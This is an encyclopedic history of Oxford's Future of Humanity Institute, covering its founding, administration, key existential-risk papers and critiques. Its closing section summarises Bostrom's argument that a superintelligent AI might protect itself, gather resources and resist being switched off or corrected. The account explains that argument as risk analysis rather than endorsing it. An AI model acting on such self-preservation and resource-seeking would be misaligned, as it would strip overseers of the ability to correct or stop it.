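# The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, 2005 to 2024

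## How the Institute began and where it sat in Oxford

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects, including what might cause human extinction and how technology might transform humanity, and how to reason carefully about these questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 on a three-year grant and directed it until the university closed it on 16 April 2024. It belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, although its researchers also came from computer science, mathematics and economics. FHI said in its closing statement that it had tried to shield them from ordinary academic pressures. At its largest it had about 40 staff. It helped to found the academic study of human extinction, as well as the fields of AI safety (research on making AI systems do what people intend and avoid serious harm)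 and AI governance (the study of the laws, institutions and policies that shape how people build and use AI).

Most of the dates below come from *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the institute's final report, written by one of its longest-serving researchers. A few come from *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025), a journalist's book with a chapter on the institute.

- 2005: Bostrom founds FHI with money from the James Martin 21st Century School, later the Oxford Martin School.
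- 2006: Work starts on ENHANCE, a European project on human enhancement. The blog Overcoming Bias opens in November.
- 2008: FHI hosts a conference on global catastrophic risks, and a book with that title comes out.
- 2011: The institute begins its turn towards AI.
- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a bestseller on the dangers of advanced AI.
- 2017: The Governance of AI Program starts.
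- 2018: The Research Scholars Programme starts, with two-year paid posts for young researchers. Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, makes FHI's largest grant.
- 2020: Ord publishes *The Precipice*, on existential risk. Restrictions on FHI's hiring and fundraising begin.
- 2021: The AI governance team leaves Oxford University and becomes an independent centre.
- 2023: An offensive email that Bostrom wrote in 1996 comes to light. The university suspends him, investigates and reinstates him. Late in the year the Faculty decides not to renew the remaining staff contracts.
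- 2024: The university closes FHI.

Bostrom, born in Sweden in 1973, had studied philosophy, mathematics, physics and computational neuroscience. He was also a transhumanist, someone who wants to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans well past their present limits, and in 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. His colleagues at the Institute included Anders Sandberg, another Swede, who had a doctorate in computer science on neural-network models of memory and, like Bostrom, belonged to an online transhumanist community called the Extropians. Toby Ord had moved from computer science into philosophy and had pledged to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance. Eric Drexler was an engineer who had made his name with nanotechnology, the idea of building things with atomic precision. Stuart Armstrong worked on the technical side of AI safety.

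Ough counts Drexler among the early hires, but Sandberg says that Drexler arrived in 2011 and that Armstrong was appointed the same year. The Institute's *Archived Papers* include a 2010 technical report by Armstrong, so he was evidently involved with the Institute before his appointment.

### Four terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would meet the second condition, even if everyone survived its arrival. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe worldwide harm, whether or not humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed a billion people and then ended would be a global catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if civilisation never recovered.

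Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. It starts from the idea that a person's wellbeing counts the same whenever that person lives, and adds that far more people may live in the future than are alive now. Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste", published in 2003, before FHI existed, gave the view much of its impetus. He cited a loose estimate that each century of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies forgoes at least 10^46 potential human lives. But he concluded that reducing existential risk matters much more than speed, because delay loses a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. As Sandberg notes, the argument assumes an ethics that adds up the good across everyone who might ever live. Someone who thinks nothing is lost when a person is never born can reject the argument at its first step.

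Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill were among its founders. Ord's early concern was global poverty, and he argued that health programmes in poor countries differ so much in cost-effectiveness that a careless choice between them could lose 99% of the benefit. The movement later took up existential risk, largely under FHI's influence. FHI learned from the movement to pick research topics by asking where its extra effort would make the most difference.

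### An institute inside a faculty

Despite its name, FHI was a group inside the Faculty, which employed its staff on the university's behalf. Although Bostrom could decide what his researchers studied, he could not hire them, pay them or keep them on by himself.

A foundation that wanted to support FHI made its grant through Oxford. The university had to approve the grant, and administrators then had to release the money into FHI's account within the Faculty before anyone could spend it. Sandberg recalls that one small grant still took an enormous amount of correspondence to reach that account after the funder and the university had both approved it.

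Appointment panels included Faculty members from outside the institute, so candidates had to satisfy them as well as Bostrom. Sandberg writes that it was nearly impossible to arrange a senior post for someone whose home discipline was not philosophy. Pay followed university scales regardless of how much donors gave. Bostrom told Ough about a Yale Law School graduate who began at FHI as an unpaid intern and then took a low-level administrative job that paid "next to nothing, because of university salary rules".

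Because grants run out, staff whose salaries come from them have fixed-term posts, which at FHI usually lasted two or three years. Sandberg counts this among the institute's strengths. He says dismissing people at Oxford was "basically impossible", and short contracts let FHI take risks on unusual candidates and part with those who did not work out. He guesses that about 30% were offered an extension. But FHI therefore depended on a steady supply of new and renewed contracts. If the Faculty stopped approving them, FHI would lose its staff within a few years without dismissing anyone.

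The Oxford Martin School was outside this chain. When James Martin endowed it, Times Higher Education (2005) reported that it would have a small central hub and "changeable spokes", each a research institute in its own subject. The School worked across Oxford's faculties and colleges. Sandberg remembers warmly that, under its director Ian Goldin, it pressed researchers to say how their work could change the world and helped those who had an answer reach policymakers. FHI's role in the School was to look for long-term issues that the more specialised institutes would miss. The School was a sympathetic patron but not FHI's employer, and FHI stayed with its employer after the School's direct funding ended in the 2010s (Oxford Martin School, *The Future of Humanity Institute*).

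This account of the university's administrative arrangements relies mostly on Sandberg and Bostrom, who found them frustrating. That frustration may have affected how they described the arrangements, which are ordinary for a research group in a British university.

### The founding

By 2003 Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty at Oxford. According to the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, a community wiki, he held a British Academy fellowship that ran until 2005. If so, his post was about to expire when FHI received its funding.

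Martin had grown rich in information technology, written more than a hundred books and bought a private island in Bermuda. He believed that the 21st century would make or break humanity, and in 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million to found the School. In *Dr James Martin*, the Oxford Martin School calls this the largest donation in the university's more than 900 years.

Julian Savulescu, an Oxford philosopher who shared Bostrom's interest in human enhancement, told him that Martin planned to fund research on the future at the university. Bostrom, who had already come across Martin, made his case to the university's fundraising office.

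FHI's staff had a better story. In their version the university seated Bostrom near Martin at a dinner for donors, Bostrom held forth on existential risk and transhumanism, and Martin was "blown away". This is hearsay. Ough presents it as "FHI lore" and explains in a footnote that Bostrom can no longer recall which dinner happened when, while Martin died in 2013. Bostrom himself insists that there was no single turning point. (Ough is less careful by the end of his chapter, where the two men sit side by side at dinner as a plain matter of fact.)

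FHI received only a small portion of the benefaction, enough to fund a few people for three years. Its launch page still said it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding its own long-term prospects". It promised four research programmes. One was on global catastrophic risks. Two were on human enhancement, covering how science might improve people's cognitive abilities, healthy lifespan and mood, and what different cultures think of such changes and why. The last was on future technologies in general, with AI included only as an example, alongside molecular manufacturing.

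Sources disagree about who the first three researchers were. Ough writes that Bostrom hired three people, including Sandberg, who interviewed before assessors from the Faculty in July 2005 and arrived in January 2006. But according to the University of Oxford Philosophy Faculty's *Anders Sandberg* page, Sandberg spent 2006 and 2007 as a researcher at a neighbouring centre and became an FHI fellow only in 2007. The wiki's other early fellows are Rebecca Roache, who worked on the ethics of enhancement and new technology, and Rafaela Hillerbrand and Nicholas Shackel, who both came in December 2006. The Future of Humanity Institute's page on former staff confirms 2006 for Roache. Ough also calls Ord one of Bostrom's first selections. The three salaried posts probably went to Roache, Hillerbrand and Shackel, with Sandberg doing FHI's work on another budget.

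It can't have made much difference day to day. Sandberg and Bostrom even lodged in the same house, owned by Derek Parfit, the moral philosopher whose writing on future people is one of the sources of longtermism.

FHI's neighbour was the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, founded in 2003 and directed by Savulescu. Sandberg writes that FHI "incubated inside and alongside" it for a long time. The two shared offices in Littlegate House, on St Ebbe's Street, and stayed close until FHI moved out in 2021. Savulescu also ran a second programme funded by Martin, the Program on the Ethics of the New Biosciences. Its first newsletter (BEP 2006) described FHI as a "fellow James Martin Project at the Philosophy Faculty" and advertised weekly graduate seminars on topics relevant to both, as well as a joint launch conference that October. Discussion in those seminars helped to shape *Human Enhancement*,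 which Savulescu and Bostrom edited for Oxford University Press. The connection must have helped FHI with its hosts, since arguments in medical ethics may have been more familiar to a philosophy faculty than forecasts of machine intelligence.

### The early work

FHI's first major project was ENHANCE, which ran from 2006 to 2008 with European Union funding. The Oxford partners, FHI and the Uehiro Centre, handled the part on cognitive enhancement, which covered drugs, devices and training that might improve memory, attention or intelligence in healthy people. Sandberg says the team produced the deliverables that the grant required and used the project as cover for working on the questions it really cared about.

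This period still produced good philosophy. In 2006 Bostrom and Ord published the reversal test, which can be applied to the objection that making people more intelligent would do harm on balance. The objector is asked whether making people less intelligent would do good. If the answer is no, the objector is committed to saying that present human intelligence happens to be at or near the best level, and owes some reason for thinking so. Without one, the likelier explanation for the objection is status quo bias, a preference for how things are merely because they are that way. The test isn't decisive, because an objector can reply that the change itself would have drawbacks or risks, or that evolution has already tuned the trait.

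Bostrom and Sandberg took up that last reply in a 2009 chapter, which proposes a rule of thumb for judging enhancements by asking why evolution has not already made the change if it is such a good idea. Sometimes there is a good answer. For example, a brain that burns more energy is less of a disadvantage now that food is plentiful, and natural selection would never have favoured a change that made people happier without giving them more descendants. Under the rule, the body should be left alone when there is no such answer.

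By about 2010 FHI was winding down its work on enhancement. Sandberg says this was because existential risk and AI had come to seem more urgent, and because the academic debate on enhancement was stuck in fixed positions.

FHI also studied a stranger subject, whole brain emulation, which means copying the functional structure of a nervous system into software by an automated process. A brain would be scanned in fine detail, and the scan would be turned into a computational model and run. FHI held a workshop on the subject at St Hilda's College on 26 and 27 May 2007. Sandberg and Bostrom developed the results into *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), which set out the technical advances that emulation would require. This approach was typical of FHI. Nobody could build an emulation, but the roadmap turned a vague prospect into a list of problems that neuroscientists and microscope-makers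 could work on. Sandberg says that many of the "blue-sky visions of 2007" had become practical reality by a follow-up workshop in 2023, though he concedes that the field has stayed small.

The conference on global catastrophic risks ran in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008. AI was one topic among several, and the speakers included Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI with no university post. According to a LessWrong post, *link dump future of humanity institute technical reports*, the organisers also informally surveyed participants for their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The day after the conference closed, policy specialists met at the School to discuss what governments might do about such risks. Tickell (2008) wrote up the discussion in *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks*.

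The book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, appeared the same year. Its contributors analysed asteroid impacts, nuclear war, totalitarianism and advanced nanotechnology, among other threats. People had studied several of these before, mostly in separate disciplines. Covering them in one book invited comparisons that no single discipline would make, about which threat was most likely, which would be worst and where any additional money should go. Sandberg regards the book and the conference as the key achievements of the early years because they brought a field together.

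Overcoming Bias, a group blog about rationality that opened on 20 November 2006, reached a different public. Its early contributors included Bostrom, Sandberg, Roache, Shackel and Yudkowsky. Ough writes that FHI staff co-founded it, while according to the wiki, the economist Robin Hanson, an FHI research associate, started it with support from FHI. The blog gave the institute a place to publish half-finished ideas. On 1 January 2009 Bostrom used it to propose a "parliamentary model" for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. They imagine that each theory sends delegates to a parliament in proportion to how probable they think it is, and they do what the delegates decide after bargaining and voting. The blog later became Hanson's own. Its offshoot LessWrong, which started in February 2009, became a main meeting place for people worried about AI.

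FHI reported 40 journal papers for November 2005 to July 2007, with 32 more in preparation, as well as 43 articles and book chapters, 5 books, and 20 reprints and translations. Sandberg says it had three salaried researchers in these years besides Bostrom. Two journal papers a month is too many for four people, so the count presumably includes work by associates and work that people had begun elsewhere.

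Some of this work was also not what FHI wanted to write. Sandberg concedes that "a fair amount" may have been research to satisfy grants, and that this caused worry inside the institute about its lack of focus. He reprints a LessWrong comment by someone at FHI, who wrote that without enough unrestricted money "we have to chase academic funding pots", which meant doing less relevant work. The writer feared that private donors would then take that work as a reason not to give. Given how small the institute was, the count is better evidence of what a new group had to do to look respectable at Oxford than of what it had found out.

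### The sources

Nearly everything on record about life inside FHI comes from people who worked there. Sandberg, who took comments from former colleagues, warns that his account "will not be unbiased, nor complete". Ough's chapter rests largely on interviews with former staff. He clearly liked the place, but he also reports complaints about Bostrom's management and includes the views of Carla Cremer, a former research scholar who thought much of the research poor. Agreement between the two accounts is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because Ough interviewed Sandberg and quotes his report, FHI's surviving website recommends Ough's chapter, and Bostrom hosts it on his own site. There is very little on record from the Faculty or the university. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the Faculty in 2018, declined to comment to Ough, and the university answered detailed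 questions with the statement it had already issued on the closure, three sentences about reviewing its research structures and valuing FHI's contribution. An employer can have good reasons not to discuss a quarrel with its staff, so this silence doesn't show that the staff's version is true. Staff memories of dates and job titles can be checked against newsletters and web pages from the time, as with Sandberg's first job, but the evidence about what the Faculty wanted, and why, is mostly the word of people who had fallen out with it.

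## Research on existential risk: four papers worked through

FHI inherited much of its research programme from two papers that Bostrom wrote before he founded it. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. He complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about such risks. He thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%.

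The part of the definition about lost potential also covers futures in which humanity survives. Besides "bangs", which are sudden extinctions, Bostrom listed "crunches", in which people live on but never reach the enhanced, "posthuman" condition that transhumanists hope for. Under this definition, a human race that lived for a million years without advanced technology would have suffered an existential disaster.

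### Safety before speed

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement, and goes on to conclude that safety matters more than speed. Our supercluster of galaxies contains roughly 10^13 stars. If each could support 10 billion people, more than 10^13 potential lives would be lost for every second of delay in settling them. If minds could run on star-powered computers, the loss would be about 10^29 a second, but the argument holds even with the smaller figure.

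This looks like a case for hurrying, but galaxies last for billions of years, while nothing anyone does now is likely to move the date of settlement by more than a few decades. If the future lasts a billion years, 1% of it is ten million years. So cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of at least that long. (As the wiki entry *astronomical waste* points out, later writers mostly use the phrase for what extinction would destroy, although Bostrom meant the cost of delay.)

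The empirical premises are that people could one day settle other star systems and that something we do today can change the odds of their getting there. The moral premises are that future lives would be worth living, that their value adds up in full however many there are and however far off, and that creating a happy person is good in itself. The last moral premise is that we should choose whatever has the highest expected value, which means weighting each outcome's value by its probability.

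Bostrom showed that he could relax some of these assumptions. For example, a modest discount on future goods need not change his conclusion. The premise about creating people matters much more. If our duties are only to people who already exist or will exist whatever we do, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003, a loss Bostrom considered roughly comparable to that from world poverty and disease. Preventing extinction would then be very important but would not outweigh everything else. Speed would also matter again, because even a small chance that people now alive could live to enjoy a settled galaxy gives them a reason to want it settled sooner.

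Expected value reasoning is vulnerable to a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If a large enough stake outweighs any improbability, anyone who describes a big enough disaster can demand almost anything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on AI risk, contains a common reply, that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Bostrom could say the same about his 25%. But that number was a subjective judgement, so the argument needed better estimates of the risks as well as a defence of its ethics.

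### The natural extinction rate

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) bases its estimate on how long humans have already survived. Nobody can measure this rate directly, and adding up the known hazards doesn't work well because the list may be missing some.

"An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" (2019) assumes that a species faces a constant yearly risk, μ, of extinction from natural causes. The chance of surviving t years is then e^(−μt). Fossils from Ethiopia show that modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, μt is about 14.3, and the chance of lasting that long is roughly 6 in 10 million. At 1 in 87,000, μt is 2.3 and the chance is about 10%. Using an earlier date for the origin of humanity lowers the upper limit on the yearly risk.

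| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly risk at which survival has a 10% chance | Yearly risk at which it has a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Each figure is the probability of surviving given the rate, not the probability of the rate given that we survived. Someone with strong independent reasons to think nature is dangerous could still believe the risk is above 1 in 87,000, but would need extraordinary reasons to believe it is far above 1 in 14,000. The last row deserves less weight than the others because several species of *Homo* died out during those two million years while the genus survived.

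A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 comes to about 1 in 870 per century. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that their bounds were consistent with the extinction rates of mammals and the lifespans of other human species. Large volcanic eruptions can happen more often than once every 87,000 years without breaking the limit, because they evidently don't each kill everyone. By one estimate, eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen every 17,000 years. The largest of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

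The bound covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined. It does not apply to nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, and modern travel could make even a natural disease worse than any our ancestors faced. The paper cites John F. Kennedy's guess that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand ended in extinction, the risk in 1962 would still have been more than four times the 1 in 14,000 limit. That is a reason to study human-made risks first, as FHI mostly did, though the paper describes its estimate of those risks as much more speculative than the bound.

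### The anthropic shadow

Humanity's survival so far might be poor evidence that it is safe, because if it had died out, nobody would be here to estimate the risk. Bostrom raised this worry in 2002 but left it unresolved. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that this effect leads us to underestimate the risk of disasters that could cause human extinction.

Let P be the chance that an enormous eruption happens in some period, and Q the chance that humanity survives it. By Bayes's rule, the chance that a survivor finds an eruption in the past is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). With P at 50% and Q at 10%, this is 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11, so the true chance is 5.5 times as high as the one survivors observe. The ratio between the two grows without limit as Q falls towards zero. "Anthropic Shadow" therefore concludes that history gives no grounds for confidence about events that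 would certainly kill everyone. The title is the paper's name for the region of unobservable disasters. No geologist could find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck in the last million years, because the impact would have left no one to look for it.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled the problem. They supposed that after humans appear, some further step, such as language or science, has to happen before anyone can study the past. If extinction were common, the few lineages that reached this step would have reached it unusually fast and would look back on a shorter history than ours. Even if the step normally takes billions of years, the bounds change by less than a factor of two. The correction is large only if the step takes a nearly fixed time, close to 200,000 years, with almost no chance of happening early. They found this implausible, partly because art and advanced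 tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Teruji Thomas argues that there was nothing to correct. Thomas worked at the Global Priorities Institute, the other longtermist research group in the Faculty, and he thanks Ord, among others, for comments. His main point is that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, and it makes no difference that we could not easily have had other evidence.

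An invented example shows why. Take 1,000 dangerous planets, where P is 50%, and 1,000 quiet ones, where P is 10%, with Q at 10% on both. Eruptions strike 500 dangerous planets, and life survives on 50 of them. They strike 100 quiet planets, and life survives on 10. A survivor who finds evidence of an eruption in the rocks should therefore compare 50 with 10 and put the odds that the planet is dangerous at five to one. A distant astronomer who saw the eruption but did not know whether life survived it would compare 500 with 100 and reach the same odds. Extinction removed nine-tenths of the planets with eruptions from both groups, so it did not change the odds.

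The figure of 1 in 11 is correct, since 50 of the 550 surviving dangerous planets have had an eruption, but it assumes that the eruption rate is already known. For someone who doesn't know the rate, survival is itself evidence about it, because 910 quiet planets still have life and only 550 dangerous ones do. Thomas accuses Ćirković and his colleagues of leaving this evidence out, a form of base-rate neglect. He makes the same criticism of the models that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used, but correcting this would strengthen their result, because their simple bound would then need no adjustment.

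Thomas grants that his answer depends on a disputed choice about how people should reason when they are uncertain who or where they are. A defender of the anthropic shadow could still resist his answer by supposing that life exists on so many planets that somebody was bound to survive somewhere, and then adopting a suitable rule about which observers count as being in our position. The rule would have to be strange, though, and Thomas has the stronger argument.

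### Flawed arguments and particle colliders

Some risk estimates come from theory instead of history, and these can be extremely small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, which a journal published in 2010, asked how far to trust them. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, its authors have estimated the chance of catastrophe given that their argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument's being sound, the probability we want is

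P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

If the argument looks solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and the chance of disaster given a flaw is also one in a thousand, then the possibility of expert error adds a risk of one in a million. That is nearly all of the new total, which is about a thousand times the report's figure. The same adjustment would hardly change an estimate of 10%, so the problem is specific to tiny probabilities.

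One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also cite hospital studies in which 1–2% of drug administrations had the wrong dose. They distinguish errors of theory, modelling and calculation. The 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test involved a modelling error. Its designers understood the physics but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model, and the explosion reached 15 megatons when they had expected four to eight.

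The Snyder-Beattie paper, a later work that Ord co-wrote, was published with two small errors, neither of which affects its conclusion. It gives the chance of surviving 200,000 years at a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 as 1 in 200 million, but its formula yields about 1 in 485 million. It also treats an eruption every 17,000 years as more frequent than its limit of 1 in 14,000 per year, when it is less frequent.

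The test case was particle physics, where some people feared that colliders might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of the same, or black holes that would swallow it. The main reassurance was that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or stars. For the collider at Brookhaven in the United States, physicists used a version of this argument to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the reasoning. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

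They also thought they could point to a proven flaw. In 2005 Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark noticed that the cosmic-ray argument ignored the selection effect behind the anthropic shadow, and recalculated the risk to allow for it. By then the Brookhaven collider had been running for five years. If Thomas is right, however, the omission was harmless and the correction was mistaken. Either way, capable researchers published a bad argument about the end of the world and nobody noticed for years, which lends some support to Ord's case.

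The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, at CERN near Geneva, was better constructed, because each of its arguments was meant to hold even if the previous ones failed. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that black holes would decay at once, that any which didn't would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and that if both claims were wrong, the long lives of dense stars still ruled out fast-growing black holes. They published no probability, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at FHI's 2008 conference of odds below 10^-40, which is more confidence than any human argument can justify.

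Ord and colleagues therefore worked backwards from an acceptable level of risk. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, not counting future generations. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, then P(X|not A)P(not A), the probability that the safety argument is flawed and disaster occurs, must stay below 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 of this quality is seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be under 0.15%, and they saw no good reason to be that confident. They concluded that CERN should not rely on the safety report alone.

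This last number is the weak point. A flaw in a proof that an event can't happen doesn't make the event likely, and a physicist might reasonably say that 0.15% is far too high for something that no well-supported theory predicts. Ord and colleagues reply that the physicist should argue for a lower figure, and that this work would also need people from outside physics. CERN switched the collider on in September 2008, and on Thomas's view the Earth's survival since then counts as evidence that it was safe.

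### The unilateralist's curse

A risk estimate also has to reach somebody who can act on it, and often many people can act without consulting the others. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom mentioned Australian researchers who accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse, and who quickly published the work. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examined what happens when several well-meaning people each face such a choice.

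Suppose that five scientists could each publish a dangerous discovery, that publishing would do more harm than good, and that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that somebody publishes. This is so even though nobody is selfish or biased towards acting, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone. In general, if each of N people misjudges with probability p, the chance that someone acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows.

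Auctions have the same structure. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that all the other bidders valued the item less than the winner did, so the winner has often paid too much. But the calculation assumes that people err independently. Five scientists who trained together and read the same journals will tend to be right or wrong together, which weakens the curse.

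Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who brought European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many landowners could have done it, and it took only one who thought a few rabbits would do little harm. The curse also applies when any one member of a group can block an action, as with vetoes in the United Nations Security Council.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes that people who are each able to act alone should make themselves less likely to do so, and suggests several ways. The simplest is to share information and talk. If that is impossible, a person can allow for the curse privately by asking how good the action would look if everyone else had judged it bad. In the paper's model, when only one person is able to act, that person should go ahead whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. With two people, each should act only if the estimate is at least 0.54 times the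 size of a typical error, and with four the threshold rises to one typical error.

The other approach is to keep one's opinion but let someone else decide. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the curse. More practically, people can follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or imagine how one would go. In 1974 American biologists paused research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety rules, which they did at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

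The obvious objection is that conformity has a poor record too. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, when most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle throughout history might not have done good overall. They answer that we may remember the successful mavericks and forget the others, and that past societies were so deferential that the curse may have been a useful counterweight. A blog post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, uses this concession to argue against them. The concession is a large one, because the mathematics shows only that a group of independent judges will act too often if nothing else restrains them, and most groups have many other restraints.

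The paper is also hard to reconcile with Bostrom's earlier advice. In 2002 he argued that a powerful nation might have to strike pre-emptively, and alone if necessary, to stop another country developing a technology that could destroy the world. The paper implies that a government considering such a strike should be wary of its own confidence.

### The critique by Cremer and Kemp

In December 2021, Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, and Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, criticised the foundations of the field in "Democratising Risk". They argued that its most influential framework, which they named the "techno-utopian approach", depends on transhumanism, longtermism and a utilitarian ethics that adds up wellbeing across all possible people. Few people hold these views, yet the framework's conclusions concern everyone. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers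 to separate the study of how humanity might die out from the question of what would be lost, to borrow more from established risk assessment, and to give a wider public a say in what to do. They also feared that such high stakes could be used to justify dangerous measures, such as the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom discussed in later work. The same concern applies to his passage on pre-emptive strikes.

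The two said that colleagues had urged them not to publish, partly for fear of upsetting funders. Such a worry would have been natural in a field with so few donors.

Their criticism applies directly to Bostrom's two founding papers, because a definition that counts the failure to become posthuman as a catastrophe is not neutral. It mostly does not apply to the four later papers. People can accept the bound on natural extinction whatever moral theory they hold, and Ord and colleagues made their case against the collider report by counting only people already alive. Bostrom and colleagues had even moved partway toward the critics on public participation, since they considered whether everyone affected by a decision should vote on it and left the question open.

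titotal (2026) makes a separate demand for better methods in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, based on the winner's curse. When people rank causes by uncertain estimates, the top causes rank highly partly because of errors in their favour, and titotal asks how much this has inflated the case for existential risk.

Defenders of the field have mainly answered that it doesn't need the philosophy. Ord's *The Precipice*, published the year before the critique, had already drawn on duties to the past and present as well as the future. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use, would justify spending far more on preventing catastrophes for the sake of people now alive. They added that a democracy could accept this policy but not the sacrifices a strict longtermist might ask for. This is a good answer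 for pandemics and nuclear war, where economists can put a price on the deaths. It doesn't help with Bostrom's crunches, because economists can't price what is lost if everyone lives comfortably but nobody ever becomes posthuman.

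## Superintelligence and the turn to AI safety

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk in general, with one chapter on AI. Sandberg says the chapter soon grew beyond its planned scope, because the problem of machines far cleverer than people was much deeper than Bostrom had expected. Bostrom published it as a separate book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, in 2014. Ord published a general book on existential risk in 2020.

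FHI turned toward AI safety as Bostrom's manuscript developed. A study group on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do roughly whatever a human mind can, discussed his drafts and also wrote its own papers. Armstrong took a post in technical AI safety in 2011. Daniel Dewey, who worked on how a machine might learn what to value, took another in 2012.

FHI also started to hold conferences on AI. Participants at the first, in January 2011, received an early manuscript of the book and heard a talk by Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind. In December 2012 FHI hosted the AGI conference, a meeting of researchers who wanted to build artificial general intelligence, and followed it with a conference on what would happen if they succeeded. Stuart Russell, co-author of the best-known AI textbook, gave the keynote at another FHI conference in September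 2013. Few mainstream thinkers expected fast progress in AI when the conferences began, so it was unusual for a philosophy faculty to host them.

### The argument of the book

By superintelligence Bostrom meant an intellect that greatly outperforms people in nearly every field. His case for worrying about it runs roughly like this:

1. People could build a superintelligent machine.
2. It could have almost any final goal, including a pointless one.
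3. Almost any final goal would give it reasons to protect itself and gather resources.
4. Acting on those reasons could kill people, who might try to switch it off and who use things it could use.
5. It might become powerful so quickly that nobody could correct it.

The claim about final goals is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) defended in *The Superintelligent Will*, an article he reworked as a chapter of the book. He held that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On his view, a highly intelligent machine could want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. He allowed for a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that strongly wanted to be unintelligent might not remain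 intelligent for long.

Bostrom gave several reasons why a highly intelligent machine might keep counting sand, although many people's first reaction is that it would surely see the task is pointless. David Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, in which case learning more facts need not change the machine's goals. Even if Hume was wrong, the man in Parfit's example, who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, may be irrational but could still be a superb planner. And even if some moral truths move everyone who fully grasps them, a machine might plan brilliantly and lack whatever it takes to grasp them. Bostrom's argument succeeds partly because he defines "intelligence" to exclude wisdom, but the definition is fair because planning ability is what would make the machine dangerous.

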